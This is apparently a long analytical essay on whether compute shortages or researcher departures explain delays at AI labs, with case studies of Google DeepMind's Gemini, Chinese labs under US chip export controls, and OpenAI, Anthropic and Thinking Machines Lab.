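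The recovery supports their account, because Gemini improved most where it had been weakest. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of long computer tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4% and Argon 57%. Meanwhile, the share of factual questions that Gemini answered correctly fell from 55% to 50%. By November, Neon matched the best Claude models on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents.

If Google had neglected coding since the summer of 2025, it is odd that in February Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top scores on both of the coding tests Artificial Analysis used at the time. Perhaps the neglect mainly affected longer, less structured tasks, since the same model was already behind on GDPval-AA. Or Google may have been doing reasonably well at coding until its rivals sped up in the spring.

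Low morale probably worsened the delays, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that it was contributing. In April Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and more than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. At least one safety researcher, Alex Turner, resigned over it. Other employees said they were burnt out from trying to catch up, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

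Google disputes that morale affected its models. The timing supports this, since Google was already losing its lead when the Pentagon deal came, and the decisions about coding came even earlier. Some of the low morale was plainly a result of being behind. Google also finished Argon only about two months after the Axios report, following a reorganisation that upset many of the London staff, so low morale evidently didn't prevent it from building a strong model.

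### Too few TPUs, and arguments about them

Two people told Cai that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding. Four said bureaucracy had made Google slower than its rivals to release models. DeepMind was also competing for TPUs with Google's cloud division, which was selling capacity to other labs, including Anthropic. Pichai told investors in July that Google would keep building infrastructure to ease the shortage.

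This explanation overlaps with the neglect of coding, because giving a team too few chips is one way of neglecting it. The size of the delay also suggests that the distribution of resources mattered more than the total. If work on Gemini 3.5 Pro began when its predecessor came out in February, Google planned to spend about four months on it. After six months it still wasn't ready, so progress was at most two-thirds of the planned rate. With a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1, a lab would have to lose 74% of its research labour, or 44% of its compute, to slow down that much.

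Nobody has reported losses on that scale across DeepMind. But one team could easily have had 44% less compute than it needed if other project leaders kept winning arguments over chips. DeepMind also pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, so it had to divide its chips among more projects.

More TPUs would have helped, since Google could have supported coding without taking chips from anyone else. But Anthropic put coding first even though it had to get its chips from other companies, so Google's priorities probably mattered at least as much as the shortage.

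A lab can also change its priorities much faster than it can build data centres or train new experts, which may be why Google recovered so quickly. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is going badly, the usual response is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". The engineer said coding was in "big focus" by August. Brin had also been using his influence as co-founder to move resources, particularly towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

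Kavukcuoglu credits recursive self-improvement for both the better models and the faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. These systems may have helped without being the main reason for the recovery. The head of a lab has an interest in presenting a recovery as a technical breakthrough rather than the correction of a management mistake, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also using AI in their research.

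### Two forecasts from August

Forecasters expected a much slower recovery, if any. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". Gemini 4 Carbon took first place 82 days later. In July they had also thought that Meta and xAI would probably both have better models than Google by the end of the year. Both did by August, but Google was ahead of them again in mid-November.

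Kan and colleagues took the August exits as a sign that the people closest to Gemini 4 had a low opinion of it. This was a reasonable guess, because insiders know more about a model than outsiders do. But Dean and the other founders had a new idea and easy access to money, so they could have left regardless of what they thought of the model.

The forecast rested on Google's culture as well as the departures. Kan and colleagues considered whether new leaders might do better, but dismissed the possibility because they thought the problem was a slow, timid and bureaucratic culture rather than Dean or Shazeer. Google presumably had much the same culture in October as in August, so the forecast's failure is also evidence against that explanation, or at least against the idea that such a culture makes recovery impossible.

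*When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, was more cautious but also far too pessimistic. It gave a median date of 15 June 2027 for a general release and only a 10% chance of a release before 15 March. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), called Argon the flagship when Google released it worldwide in October. The release came eight months before the median date and five months before 15 March.

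Part of the error may have come from the starting date. FutureSearch assumed that pre-training began on 21 July, the day Google first publicly teased Gemini 4. That would have left Google 84 days for pre-training, post-training, testing and release. Olmo 3, a far smaller model, took about 56 days to train alone, and OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. Google may have become much faster, but pre-training more likely began well before 21 July.

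### What the leavers may have left in Gemini 4

An early start to pre-training would also mean that the people who left contributed more to Gemini 4. A lab settles most of a model's design and much of its training data before a large run begins. Dean and Vinyals were technical co-leads until 5 August, and Shazeer until June, so all three probably helped make those choices. Argon's success would then be partly theirs, so it can't be used to judge how well Google does without them.

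Carbon and Neon add less evidence than two separately built models would. They came out within seven weeks of Argon, too soon for Google to have designed and trained each one from scratch, so they probably share much of Argon's pre-training. A flagship that Google begins to plan after August 2026 will be a better test of the departures' effect. If the loss of a senior colleague takes nine months to a year to show, as evidence from the life sciences loosely suggests, the effects of the June exits would begin to appear between March and June 2027, and those of the August exits between May and August 2027.

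The departures might also harm research outside Gemini. Three people told Cai that staff who reported to some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research not directly related to training Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their projects. If it moved those people and their chips to Gemini, the departures may have helped the next few models but made Google less likely to produce another idea as important as the Transformer, a loss that rankings wouldn't show for years.

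On the other hand, the exits may have helped Google in a more lasting way. Disagreements between project leaders had held back work on coding, and by August only one of Gemini's co-leads remained. Kavukcuoglu may have found it easier to decide which projects got TPUs because he had fewer people to persuade. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the exits helped the recovery or whether it happened in spite of them.

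## Chinese labs working with fewer chips

Google could give its coding teams more chips by taking them from other projects. Chinese labs can't fix their shortage by moving chips between projects, because American export controls stop them from buying the best ones. The controls are the closest thing to an experiment in taking compute away from labs. The US government imposed them for strategic reasons, so a lab's poor results can't have caused its shortage, though poor results can cause researchers to leave.

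The comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer chips, though, because Chinese labs also differ from American ones in how much money they have, how much they pay and when they began collecting certain kinds of data.

### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022 the US has limited sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It later restricted high-bandwidth memory, which the chips need. The rules keep changing. In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

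Chinese labs can also smuggle chips, rent them through the cloud or buy them from Huawei, but Huawei makes very few. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, which suggests that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much compute.

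The gap between individual labs is smaller, but still large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Both are among China's smaller labs, and internet companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have more chips. But China's largest data centres are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

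### DeepSeek's efficiency and its delay

DeepSeek showed how much a lab could do with limited chips. According to its technical report, training V3, a model released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. That was less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, followed in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

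The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed a launch planned for May. Labelling the training data also took longer than expected, according to the same report.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model, in April 2026, 15 months after R1. It had improved V3 several times in between, so only some of those months were delay. In its paper on one of those versions, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

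DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but nothing shows that it used them for pre-training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips when running a model, and of eight to ten in large training runs. Epoch AI describes the software for programming Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

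However, training a large model on Chinese chips is possible. The delivery company Meituan reported using more than 50,000 domestic chips to train LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible. But LongCat's performance is well below the frontier. Cunningham calculates that a training run the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips and about five days on the same number of GB300s.

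### What Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors

In July 2026 a purported record of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors began to circulate. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company paused its next fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This suggests that at least some of the document is genuine.

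Liang reportedly blamed compute for every difference between Chinese and American AI, including the difference in talent. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang thought that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute.

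In the more detailed Chinese text published by Gelonghui, a financial site, Liang put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. He said training one that size would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips, not counting chips for research. In his view, a Chinese lab could force through such a run but couldn't do enough experiments beforehand, which also gives its researchers less practice.

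Yet Liang also called a stable team DeepSeek's only core interest. He said other problems might delay the company by a year, but it would succeed as long as people stayed. The fundraising had reduced the risk of departures because employees now held valuable share options.

These views are compatible, because a lab held back by a chip shortage would still collapse if everyone left. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was asking investors for money to buy chips.

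### How many months behind

The best Chinese models are probably about six months behind the frontier in late 2026, though anything from three to nine months is plausible. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model matched a closed American one within 93 days. The American model may not have been the best available when it came out, in which case the gap to the frontier is longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro also trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months.

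Estimates from earlier in the year varied just as much. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The same month, Stanford University's AI Index declared the performance gap "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model had led by only 2.7% in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. But a lead of a few per cent can take months to make up.

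Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, made the gap look even smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed well below the latest frontier models on cybersecurity tasks.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), measures how much earlier than Kimi K3 an American model first reached the same score. The gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index is the better guide to general ability because it accounts for how hard each test is, whereas more than half of the Artificial Analysis index at the time consisted of agentic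 tasks and short coding problems.

That index has since changed, and Chinese models did worse on the new tests. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported in November that the results suggested China's open-weight models were weaker than earlier estimates implied.

Another measure of the gap is how long a follower will take to reach today's frontier. This measure gives a longer gap if the leader is speeding up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the analyst projected that Moonshot would match it in late December, 8.6 months later. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months.

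### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI considers three ways for a lab to compete against rivals with ten times its compute. The lab could find better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the output of their models.

A lab that is short of chips has a strong reason to look for ways to save compute, and it loses less when a risky idea fails in a small training run. DeepSeek's inventions include a simpler form of reinforcement learning and a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. But American labs can run more experiments, and some methods help large models more than small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore thinks labs with more compute probably find new methods faster.

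Liang reportedly disagrees about talent, and thinks whether China's best researchers stay or go abroad is mostly chance. Epoch AI says most of those who go to American institutions stay there. If that is right, Chinese labs have had a long, gradual loss of researchers as well as a shortage of chips.

Copying is often quick. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But even if a lab learned everything about a rival's model on release day, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Leading labs can copy too, particularly from the open models that Chinese labs publish. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying evidently hasn't replaced their own research.

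Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output, looks the most useful of the three. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, and about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 72%. Models trained on its output scored 62% with 32 billion parameters and 34% with 1.5 billion.

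Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distilled models may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which needs its own chips. American labs can cut off distillation by restricting access to their best models, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the current threats to Chinese labs.

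Epoch AI concludes that these methods probably can't make up for a tenfold compute gap, which is a convincing explanation of why Chinese labs haven't caught up. Its tentative explanation for why they haven't fallen further behind is that the compute gap hasn't changed much, though it expects American labs' huge new data centres to widen the gap.

### Alibaba loses Qwen's technical lead

Alibaba has faced both limits on compute and the departure of senior researchers. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of its Qwen models, resigned on 3 March 2026, as TechNode (2026) reported and Lin's post confirmed. Lin had headed the project since 2022. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left the same day, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026). Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding, had left in January. Caixin Global (2026) reported that an earlier technical head, Zhou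 Chang, had moved to ByteDance in 2024 and that Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete agreement.

Earlier in 2026, Lin had said that Chinese labs' compute was stretched thin and went mostly to current projects, while companies like OpenAI had plenty for exploring future designs (summarised in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). The shortage may have contributed to Lin's resignation. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* attributes it to fights over resources, a reorganisation and pressure to make money. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race* (Lu, 2026) cites an insider who said Alibaba had put Lin's team in competition with one led by the AI scholar Steven Hoi.

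KrASIA (2026) quoted a warning that Qwen could be delayed if the whole group left. But Alibaba had a new flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, by mid-July. It was one of the leading Chinese models until Kimi K3 overtook it by a clear margin. As with Gemini 4, though, the people who had left probably deserve some of the credit.

Alibaba's rank suggests that model quality within China doesn't depend only on chips. Huawei allocated 16,000 of its newest chips to DeepSeek and more to bigger internet companies, which ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* takes to mean ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Moonshot, a start-up, almost certainly has fewer chips than Alibaba, yet it made the better model. Among labs under the same export controls, staff and management can evidently matter more than a moderate difference in compute.

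Qwen's troubles also did little to slow Chinese AI as a whole. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese labs, so another was ready to take the lead. But these labs divide a small supply of chips among themselves, which Liang reportedly called wasteful because every lab does the same work.

### Does the gap measure compute alone?

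A rough calculation suggests that compute could explain the whole gap. If methods become six times as efficient each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the combined effect equals a 27-fold increase in compute a year. At that rate, a lab with equally good methods but a tenth of the training compute would be about eight months behind. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the 10^26 that Kaplan gives as the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A fourfold gap in compute would put Moonshot five months behind, which is almost exactly the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

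The match is partly luck. Cunningham had to guess how much data Moonshot used. If training runs have stopped growing, the same fourfold gap would correspond to nine months instead of five. Moonshot's methods may also be worse than Anthropic's, and distillation may be making up the difference.

Some of the lag comes from data labelling rather than from chips or departures. According to the questions and answers published by The Low Down (2026), Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because American labs had started earlier and China had been doing it seriously for only about half a year. He thought that more money or chips wouldn't make the work expand any faster, and that it would take about another year. But he also said in the same session that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much labelling as American labs, so money probably matters too.

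Rankings also leave out models that labs haven't released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If American labs hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese labs do, the gap in research is wider than the gap in released models.

The biggest complication is that Chinese labs have been able to follow American ones. In one forecasting model, having a tenth of the R&D compute slows progress about sixfold. If Chinese labs had progressed at a sixth of the American pace since the start of 2023, they would now be more than three years behind. That estimate may be too pessimistic, and the compute gap may have been smaller in the early years. But much of the difference between three years and the actual gap of six months must come from learning what American labs had already discovered. A compute shortage at every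 lab would therefore slow the frontier far more than the Chinese gap suggests.

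## Compute shortages at American labs and the departures they cause

American labs can buy the best chips, but even the richest labs run short when demand for their products grows faster than their data centres. They then have to divide their chips between serving customers, running experiments and training models. Some researchers who get too little compute leave, so compute shortages and departures aren't always separate causes of delay.

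### Customers or research

Anthropic had the most visible compute shortage of 2026. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in one quarter it grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the reason for its "difficulties with compute", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*. Despite the article's title, revenue roughly tripled in that quarter. At the planned rate, it would have slightly less than doubled. If usage grew as fast as revenue, it ended the quarter nearly 70% above plan.

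Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that about 40% of Anthropic's compute served customers. If the company had planned the same split for early 2026, serving every customer would have taken two-thirds of its chips and left 45% less than planned for research and training. With a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of 1, a 45% cut in experimental compute would reduce research output by about a third, as much as losing three-quarters of the lab's effective research labour.

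Anthropic instead made its customers bear at least part of the shortage by tightening usage limits on its coding agent, Claude Code, especially at peak hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks whether the company also let the product get worse to save compute. It may have, but Anthropic traced several weeks of poor performance to three bugs that its tests had missed, so not every complaint from that spring is evidence of a chip shortage.

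In May Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis, and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans the same day. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* promises the new capacity to subscribers and doesn't mention research. Researchers may still have gained compute if the lease meant Anthropic no longer had to use their chips to serve customers.

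OpenAI dealt with its compute shortage by closing Sora. Tangermann, in *Slopped Out*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products, and that Sora's bills and copyright problems did not prompt the decision. GPT-5.5 had already finished pre-training, and Sam Altman told staff that the chips would help run it, according to reporting quoted by Parekh. The closure therefore mostly moved chips from one product to another.

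Closing Sora also freed little compute. Sora cost about $1 million a day to operate, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, which averages about $137 million a day. The true share may be higher, because the operating cost probably leaves out the chips that Sora's researchers used for training. Still, the closure probably did as much to focus OpenAI's staff as to relieve its compute shortage. Greg Brockman gave both reasons when he told Stratechery that a company "so compute bottlenecked" has to prune its projects.

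It is much harder to find a lab publicly blaming a chip shortage for delaying a research project. OpenAI broke up its science team in April 2026 and moved the work to other research groups, but that was part of a wider shift towards business customers. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that the established labs often complain that they can't do open-ended research, train new models and serve customers all at once. The labs rarely say what they dropped. They have to tell customers about usage limits, but outsiders don't notice when an experiment never runs, so shortages probably delay more research than the public record suggests.

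Good engineers can also relieve a compute shortage. When ChatGPT's first users overwhelmed OpenAI's servers in 2022, a group of engineers took more efficient code for running the model from the company's research side and moved it into the product. A lab that loses such people may need more chips to serve the same customers.

### How long new capacity takes

A lab that runs short can't always solve the problem by ordering more chips. Epoch AI estimated how the wait grows with the size of the investment:

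| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

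From these figures, Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time. If a lab quadruples its compute every year, its compute grows tenfold in 20 months. If each tenfold increase took 12 months longer, growth would slow to about 2.4-fold a year, and after one year the lab would have 40% less compute than planned.

Epoch AI's own extrapolation projects a longer delay because it includes the way delays accumulate. It moves the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Investors would also rather see what one tenfold scale-up earns before paying for the next, so a delay in one postpones the decision on the next.

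The figure of one year per tenfold increase is a rough guess. The same analysis gives eight months in one place and describes four months as plausible, which would leave growth at 3.2-fold. Lead times also depend on how much a company will pay and how hard it pushes for speed. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared so far. Epoch AI assumed that the value of OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but by Brockman's figure the company's spending would triple in 2026. OpenAI was still adding capacity in November, when it agreed to a six-year deal to use 457 megawatts of AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is about a quarter of the capacity it had at the end of 2025.

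Labs have avoided some of the wait by renting data centres that already exist. Anthropic expected to have Colossus 1 within a month, whereas the five gigawatts in its April agreement with Google and Broadcom will only start to become available in 2027. xAI took five months to produce a competitive model after it began rebuilding its team, and Meta took 13. Waiting for a new data centre may therefore delay a lab longer than replacing its researchers.

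### Allocation or total supply

Whether labs can keep renting compute depends on how much of it frontier labs don't already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The five richest developers, which also include the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran things like recommendation systems, smaller labs' models, and AI for biology or robotics.

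A shortage at one lab is therefore mainly a problem of allocation, because the chips exist but other companies are using them. Anthropic isn't short of money, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October it still had more than nine-tenths of the $141 billion it had raised. But in the spring it couldn't buy a large data centre that was available immediately. When Anthropic outbids a company that isn't developing frontier models, frontier labs as a whole gain compute.

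But supply was tight for everyone in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Both have been growing faster than the industry. If together they started with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it each year while the world's total tripled, they would have two-fifths after about two and a half years and four-fifths after about five.

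The labs would then have few other users left to outbid, so their growth would depend on how fast the world can make chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping that growth at fourfold would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, and investment is already close to $1 trillion a year. Such a shortage would slow every frontier lab at once, which no lab's departures have done.

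A larger share of the world's chips doesn't guarantee better models, though. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet by that November it had one of the two best models in the world. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek was impressed by how much Anthropic had done with less compute and a smaller team, which he credited to focus and execution.

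### Buying chips from a rival

Anthropic seems to have leased Colossus 1 because it had more customers than it could serve and SpaceX was willing to spare the data centre. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. The lease increased Anthropic's compute by up to 30%, which is about ten weeks of growth for a lab that quadruples its compute every year.

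Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of Colossus 2, about twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium. If so, Anthropic evidently needs the chips soon enough to pay a competitor extra for them.

It is less clear that SpaceX had chips it couldn't use. Elon Musk said he was comfortable with the lease because training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX planned to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It was renting out older chips while installing better ones, which a company with enough researchers might also do.

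A company can make such deals even when its own researchers are short of compute. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which sells TPUs to Anthropic and has also signed a deal with OpenAI. Google sold the chips because they brought in money, even though Google DeepMind's project leaders were arguing over too few TPUs in the same year.

The 90-day notice period is also a risk for Anthropic. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or two and a half to four months' rent at the original price. Anthropic may therefore keep renting partly to avoid the cost of moving, which makes the rent a less exact measure of what the chips are worth. A rival that rents a data centre to a lab can take it back almost as quickly as it can hire away a researcher, and losing the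 data centre would reduce the lab's output much more.

### OpenAI's exits in 2026

When a lab allocates its chips, it also decides whose research goes ahead. OpenAI's research leaders regularly rank about 300 projects, and people whose projects rank low have a reason to look for jobs elsewhere.

Tworek announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He had joined in 2019, when the company had about 30 employees, and worked on the research behind o1. He left to do risky fundamental research, which he thought OpenAI could no longer support now that it put measures such as user growth first.

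More chips might have allowed that research, but compute was only one of Tworek's complaints. He said that rigid organisation charts made it hard for teams to work together, and that high pay made researchers afraid to risk their jobs on ideas that were unlikely to work. He also thought all the big labs were improving the same Transformer technology in similar ways. He linked this caution partly to spending on chips, which labs in a close race have to keep justifying.

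The link between compute shortages and departures is more direct for Bill Peebles, who built Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that he left on 17 April, weeks after OpenAI decided to close Sora. The Verge had described Sora as a compute-heavy burden that drew resources from other teams, according to eWEEK's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown*. But Sora had also lost more than half of its roughly one million users, so OpenAI might have closed it even without a chip shortage.

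Two other executives announced their exits on the same day. Kevin Weil had led the science team that OpenAI was breaking up. Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business applications, said he was leaving to spend time with his family. A compute shortage plausibly explains one of the three departures, the reorganisation explains Weil's, and Narayanan's may have had nothing to do with either.

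None of the three led the development of OpenAI's main language models, and GPT-5.5 came out six days later. Their exits probably did little to slow frontier AI. Tworek's departure may matter more, but mainly for ideas that OpenAI wasn't pursuing and that might have taken years to produce results.

Labs also lose the people who obtain their chips. Chris Malone, OpenAI's data-centre chief, left in August as the company moved from its Stargate building programme towards leasing, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. Such a departure could cause a compute shortage by delaying new capacity, though in Malone's case the change of strategy may have come first.

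### Why founders left Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. It then lost four co-founders within a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Sam Schoenholz, an early employee. Lilian Weng left in the summer, and Axios cites a report that she was also rejoining OpenAI, to work on AI that helps improve AI.

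Limited compute is a natural explanation for the departures, since all four went, or reportedly went, to labs with far more chips. Kahn and Goldman suggest that new labs struggle to get enough chips for their research because Nvidia gives priority to its biggest customers. A start-up can devote nearly all its chips to research because it has few users to serve, but even $2 billion buys few chips compared with what a frontier lab has.

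However, none of the four is on record as having left to get more chips. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the start-up's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January exits had more to do with money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, though the plans had recently improved. Weng said being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Murati told staff that the start-up had dismissed Zoph for misconduct, while OpenAI said he had already raised the possibility of leaving and that it didn't share the start-up's concerns.

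The labs with the most chips also pay the most, so where researchers go doesn't show whether they moved for compute or salary. A move to OpenAI, for example, could be for either. Tulloch has since left Meta, which offered plenty of both.

These moves probably helped frontier AI progress slightly. Experienced people left a start-up that had released only a tool for adapting other developers' models, and most of them returned to a lab with frontier models and the chips to test new ideas.

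### Counting the same delay twice

Suppose a lab's chips arrive late. The shortage directly delays its next model by two months and drives out several researchers, whose exits add another month. The shortage caused all three months of delay, because the researchers would have stayed if the chips had come on time. Treating departures as a separate cause would attribute only two of those months to compute. Keeping the researchers despite the shortage would have saved one month, so adding the effects of the shortage and the departures counts that month twice and gives four months, even though the model was only three months late.

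Outsiders may even blame the departures for the whole three months, because they hear about a famous researcher's exit within hours but seldom learn how a lab divides its chips.

Comparing many labs wouldn't solve this by itself. Labs short of chips will tend to have both more exits and later models, so exits would predict delays even if they did no harm. Comparing only labs with similar amounts of compute wouldn't fully fix the problem, because a lab's total is a poor guide to whether a particular team had enough. Google's coding teams went short even though Google owned more AI compute than any other company. Counts of departures also leave out people who stay but move to other work. In 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, which took far more people off their usual work than a typical month's exits would.

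Departures can also cause compute shortages, so the bias can run in the opposite direction. Venture capitalists dislike it when founders leave, and the former researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suspected that OpenAI had hired from Thinking Machines partly to damage its fundraising. A start-up that loses its founders, and then its investors, will end up short of chips. Anyone counting its problems would then blame compute for a delay that began with departures. This is much less likely at a lab such as Anthropic, which already has the money.

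When a large lab runs short of compute, the departures this causes probably account for only a small part of the lost research output. Suppose a 30% compute shortfall also drove away 10% of a lab's effective research labour, which would be an unusually large loss for one year. With a weight of 0.7 on compute and an elasticity of substitution of 1, the shortfall alone would cut research output by 22%, and the departures would add only two or three percentage points.

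## AI agents that do research work

Until recently, a chip shortage limited a lab's experiments but not its research labour. AI agents now do part of the research, and they run on chips that the lab could also use for experiments, so a shortage can reduce both. When a researcher leaves, the lab still loses only that person's work.

Suppose experimental compute has a weight of 0.7, people and agents have 0.15 each, and the elasticity of substitution is 1. A 30% compute shortfall that affected experiments and agents equally would cut research output by 26%, compared with 22% at a lab without agents. Departures would have to remove 87% of the lab's human research labour to match the effect of the compute shortfall, compared with 56% at the lab without agents.

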